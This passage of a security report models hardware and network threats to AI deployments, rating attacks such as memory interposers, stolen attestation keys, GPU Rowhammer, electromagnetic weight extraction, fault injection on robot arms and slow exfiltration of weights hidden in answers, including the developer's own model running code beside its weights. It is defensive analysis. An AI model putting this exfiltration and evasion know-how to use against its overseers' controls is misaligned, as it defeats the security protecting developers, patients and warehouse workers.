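- Protections assumed: confidential computing with encrypted NVLink, a register of approved CPUs, two people in the hall at all times, a cap on outgoing data.
- Attacks kept in: memory interposers, stolen attestation keys, slow leaks of weights over the network.
- Attacks left out: Rowhammer, because no outsider runs code on the GPUs. Reading weights from radiation, because it costs too much. Opening the GPU's package, because that would probably destroy the chip. Hardware trojans, because the foundry doesn't know whose model a GPU will run. OC5 attackers, because the accelerators needed to resist them aren't on sale.
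- Reopen if: anyone else's code runs on the GPUs, someone flips bits in HBM3, or someone steals an attestation key from these CPUs without touching the server.

A developer that excludes OC5 attackers from its threat model is still exposed to them. To resist such attackers, the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require isolating the network that holds the most valuable models from all outside networks. A company can't isolate the servers it uses to sell model outputs over the internet, so any model that has to withstand OC5 attackers belongs in a separate facility.

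The interposer attack stays in the threat model because TEE.fail demonstrated it on the same kinds of CPU and memory. It requires physical access and control of the host software, and the operator's staff have both. The model's size is no obstacle, because the attacker only needs to steal a 32-byte key. The register blocks keys stolen from machines elsewhere, but not a key stolen from a server in the hall. The two-person rule helps considerably. If each of 30 technicians has an independent 2% chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that at least one would accept is 45%, but the chance that at least two would is only 12%.

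Bribing one of the developer's own engineers might be cheaper, so the developer also has to limit who can read the weights. Fitting an interposer means switching off the server, but Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so one more outage may seem normal. If the hall has ten unexplained outages a day and inspecting a server takes 20 minutes, inspecting every one takes under three and a half hours of work a day. The developer can afford that and should require these inspections in the contract. It can't count on a better CPU soon, since Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix and notes that Intel has discontinued the version of SGX that resisted such attacks, partly because of its performance.

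The case for leaving out Rowhammer is different and depends on the fact that no outsider can run code on these GPUs. It can't depend on the memory being immune. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the A30, but that card has an older type of HBM, and their GPUBreach paper points out that NVIDIA's 2025 notice suggests Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. An outsider who broke in to run code would already be inside the software that handles the weights, and could copy all of them without flipping a bit. A memory error would be a late and unreliable warning of such a break-in.

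### How fast the weights could leak

With the earlier goal of losing at most 1% of the weights in 90 days, all leaks together must stay below 1.3 kB/s.

Reading weights from electromagnetic radiation is far slower than that. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues needed six minutes per weight. At that speed, one GPU doing the analysis recovers about 0.003 bytes a second. More GPUs would speed this up, but analyzing even 1% of the weights would take a billion GPU-hours. At $0.50 an hour, that would cost $500 million, or 50 times an OC4 budget.

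The network is a much bigger problem. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a cap on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to be sent. Suppose the hall serves 50,000 conversations at once, each producing 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token. The answers alone need 10 MB/s, and at that rate an attacker could send out the whole model in 28 hours.

The developer could also calculate how many bytes each answer should contain and block any excess. If unexplained traffic stays below 0.01% of the total, or 1 kB/s, an attacker can get at most 7.8 GB in 90 days, which is just within the goal. An attacker could still hide weights inside genuine answers, so the draft standard also calls for monitoring to detect hidden messages.

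### Letting a second tenant onto the GPUs

If the developer rents out idle capacity on the same GPUs, the threat model again includes Rowhammer, and also timing attacks between GPU partitions. The only remaining argument against Rowhammer is that nobody has published bit flips on this kind of memory. The timing attacks can't identify a model that isn't on any attacker's list of known models, but they might reveal the lengths of its answers. An outage would be harder to cause than on a workstation card, because NVIDIA builds error containment into its data-center GPUs.

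The second tenant can be the developer's own model rather than a customer. If the developer lets the model write and run code on the GPUs that hold its weights, that code has the same access as a co-tenant. Thiergart and colleagues would run experiments with such code on other machines and ban interactive coding on the machines that hold the weights.

Another of the reopening events has already happened on AMD CPUs. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the secret seed used to derive their attestation signing key. On servers with those CPUs, one bribed administrator might be able to carry out the attack remotely, and the two-person rule would no longer help. The developer uses Intel CPUs, so it only has to check whether a similar attack exists for them.

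### A small firm on a shared card

A firm with ten employees summarizes medical letters for clinics. It uses an open-weight language model with a LoRA adapter of 20 million weights that it trained itself. The model runs in a container on a rented RTX A6000, which the firm shares with three unrelated customers. The provider leaves ECC off.

- Assets: the letters and summaries, then the adapter.
- Attacker positions: co-tenant, who may reach control of the host software.
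- OC level: OC3 and below, excluding the provider's staff.
- Protections assumed: the IOMMU is on, and containers have no administrator rights.
- Attacks kept in: Rowhammer against page tables and weights, and reading data left in GPU memory.
- Attacks left out: timing attacks that only identify the model, because the firm names it on its website. Measuring radiation or power, because the adapter isn't worth the cost. Attacks by the provider's staff, because the firm's contract makes the provider responsible for them.
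- Reopen if: the provider changes the card, the ECC setting or the way customers share, or someone publishes a faster attack.

Rowhammer is the main threat here. An attacker who wants this firm's data has to share a card with it. If the provider has 40 such cards and assigns customers at random, renting 40 places gives a 64% chance of sharing with the firm at least once. An attacker who would take any customer's data needs only one place. With ECC off, GPUThor takes about a minute on this card. Other tenants' work might slow the attack, but even if it took 100 times as long, it would finish in about two hours.

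At the speed reported for GPUBreach, copying the adapter's 40 MB would take less than a hundredth of a second. The firm would be unlikely to notice the attack, because a card with ECC off doesn't correct or count flipped bits. Many small firms have weak passwords, which would be easier to exploit. Better passwords would help, but they wouldn't stop an attack by a stranger sharing the card.

The Next Web reported that the GPUThor code would go public on November 15, 2026, so the firm should assume that even OC1 attackers can now use it.

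The firm's threat model can safely leave out attacks that recover the adapter from the GPU's electromagnetic radiation. The attacker would need to get into the provider's building, and the leak isn't yet practical to exploit on a desktop GPU. Even if the *BarraCUDA* method worked on this card, recovering 20 million weights at six minutes each would take two million GPU-hours, which would cost $1 million at $0.50 an hour. That is the entire budget of an OC3 attacker, who could train a similar adapter for far less. The attacker would also have to leave a probe beside the server for days, and a technician might find it.

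### What turning on ECC would change

If the provider turned on ECC, preparing a takeover would take about four days instead of about a minute, although a co-tenant could still crash the card. ECC would also give the firm a warning sign in the card's count of corrected errors, which any user can read. A script that checks the count every hour and moves the letters elsewhere after a sudden jump would take almost no effort.

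A newer workstation card from the Ada generation would also help, because Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on those cards. But NVIDIA's documentation doesn't list error containment for them, so if someone did find a way to cause uncorrectable errors, one tenant could probably stop everyone's work.

The better option is to stop sharing the card. If a quarter of a card costs $0.20 an hour and a whole card $0.80, the difference is about $440 a month, a reasonable price for removing the main threat to patients' letters. Publishing the adapter would do very little to protect the letters, because they would still be on the card.

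### A robot maker with a proprietary model

A manufacturer has sold 5,000 robot arms that sort packages next to warehouse workers. Each arm contains a Jetson Orin Nano module that runs the manufacturer's own model, which has 500 million one-byte weights.

- Assets: the safety of people near the arm, then the weights.
- Attacker positions: device holder, or someone with brief physical access, such as a maintenance technician.
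- OC level: OC3 and below.
- Protections assumed: secure boot, encrypted and signed weights in storage, closed debug ports, encrypted memory.
- Attacks kept in: faults that disturb the model, faults that defeat secure boot, training a copy on the arm's behavior.
- Attacks left out: recovering the whole model from radiation, because it costs too much. Rowhammer, because the arm runs only the manufacturer's software. Hardware trojans, because the module's supplier doesn't know which product it will go into.
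- Reopen if: recovering a weight takes less than 15 seconds, someone extracts a storage key from this module, or the manufacturer publishes the weights or allows other companies' apps.

The fault attack stays in the threat model because it could injure someone. In *FATCAT*, Horvath and colleagues describe a technician or visitor who gets a few minutes alone with the arm, which is realistic in a warehouse. Their test conditions match this deployment only partly, because they used a developer kit with a small open model. They also changed the robot's software to continue with the previous plan when the model produces invalid numbers, whereas it would normally stop.

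They disturbed the start-up of the robot's model 163 times. About 27 attempts left corrupted weights in memory, and about nine of those made the model plan large, erratic movements until the next restart, a success rate of about one in 18. If each attempt takes two minutes, an attacker with ten minutes has a 25% chance of succeeding. The attack doesn't scale to the other 4,999 arms, because someone has to visit each one.

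A saboteur with the same ten minutes could loosen a bolt, which is cheaper and needs no equipment. But the fault leaves no software trace and disappears after a restart, so investigators may blame the manufacturer. A separate controller that rejects sudden jumps in the arm's planned movement has a good chance of stopping the attack. In the researchers' tests of corrupted weights on the moving arm, every plan jumped by more than 10 degrees from one step to the next, so such a controller would have caught all of them. The manufacturer should add one whether or not it expects saboteurs, because ordinary software errors can cause the same movements.

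The case for leaving out full weight recovery is weaker, because it depends almost entirely on cost. A rival can buy an arm and work on it unnoticed in its own laboratory. The published attack worked on the same module, but only on a single layer of a known network with chosen inputs, and it is harder to supply exact inputs to an arm that gets them from cameras. At six minutes per weight, recovering 500 million weights would take 50 million GPU-hours and cost $25 million, compared with an OC3 budget of $1 million. A method 25 times as fast would bring the cost down to that budget, which is the reason for the 15-second limit. For now, the rival would do better to attack secure boot and copy the decrypted model.

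### Publishing the robot's weights

If the manufacturer published its weights, the threat model would no longer include weight theft, but sabotage might become easier. An attacker could simulate faults on their own copy and choose the most damaging target before approaching a robot. Horvath and colleagues tested this method on Gemma 3 1B, an open language model, running on a larger Jetson board. In 11 of 12 cases where a fault wiped out part of the model, its answers to at least 98 of 100 test prompts were identical to the simulation's.

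A manufacturer should start checking the weights in memory when it publishes its model. Encrypting the memory isn't enough, because a disturbed block decrypts to random numbers.

### Position against goal

The three tables below rate the published evidence for each position and goal:

- Production: researchers succeeded on hardware and settings that companies use, or ordinary access is enough.
- Favorable: researchers succeeded only with helpful conditions, on similar hardware, or in part.
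- Not shown: nobody has published a successful hardware attack of this kind.

A "Production" rating doesn't mean anyone has attacked a real customer. The ratings also leave out software bugs, so a query-only user may be more dangerous than the tables suggest.

For the frontier developer's dedicated servers:

| Position | Weights | Prompts and answers | Wrong results | Outage or slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
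| Query-only user | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Co-tenant, if admitted | Not shown | Favorable: answer lengths on an H100 | Not shown: no flips found on HBM | Favorable: slower answers on an A100 |
| Host software | Favorable: Fabricked, on AMD CPUs | Favorable: Fabricked, on AMD CPUs | Not shown: tampering with GPU commands had no proven effect on answers | Production: switching off the server |
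| Physical access | Production: TEE.fail, with control of the host | Production: TEE.fail, with control of the host | Not shown | Production: unplugging the server |
| Supplier | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown: simulated wear only | Not shown |

For the small firm's shared card, with ECC off unless stated:

| Position | Weights | Prompts and answers | Wrong results | Outage or slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
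| Query-only user | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown: *Cascade* assumes code on the machine | Not shown |
| Co-tenant | Production: GPUBreach | Production: GPUBreach, which can read all GPU memory | Production: GPUBreach | Production: GPUThor, with ECC on |
| Host software | Production: reading memory | Production: reading memory | Production: changing memory | Production: switching off the server |
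| Physical access | Favorable: recording PCIe traffic | Favorable: token counts from an RTX 4090's radiation | Not shown | Production: unplugging the server |
| Supplier | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown: simulated wear only | Not shown |

The robot maker's table includes other programs on the device, in case the company ever allows them. The closest evidence of memory faults is *OpenGL GPU-Based Rowhammer Attack (Work in Progress)* (2025), which reports an average of 1,024 bit flips in five runs of over 20 hours each on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. The experiment didn't attack a model. The flips also fell in evenly spaced blocks, which is unusual for Rowhammer, so someone else should confirm the result before a manufacturer relies on it.

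| Position | Weights | Camera images and other inputs | Wrong results | Outage or slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Another program on the device | Not shown | Favorable: *SLAC*, text on Apple chips | Not shown: flips on a Raspberry Pi only | Not shown |
| Host software | Production: reading memory | Production: reading memory | Production: changing memory | Production: stopping the model |
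| Brief physical access | Not shown: measuring takes days | Favorable: radiation from an Edge TPU | Favorable: *FATCAT* | Production: unplugging the arm |
| Device holder | Favorable: *BarraCUDA*, a small part of a model | Not shown for inputs from before a theft | Favorable: *FATCAT* | Production: unplugging the arm |
| Supplier | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown: simulated wear only | Not shown |
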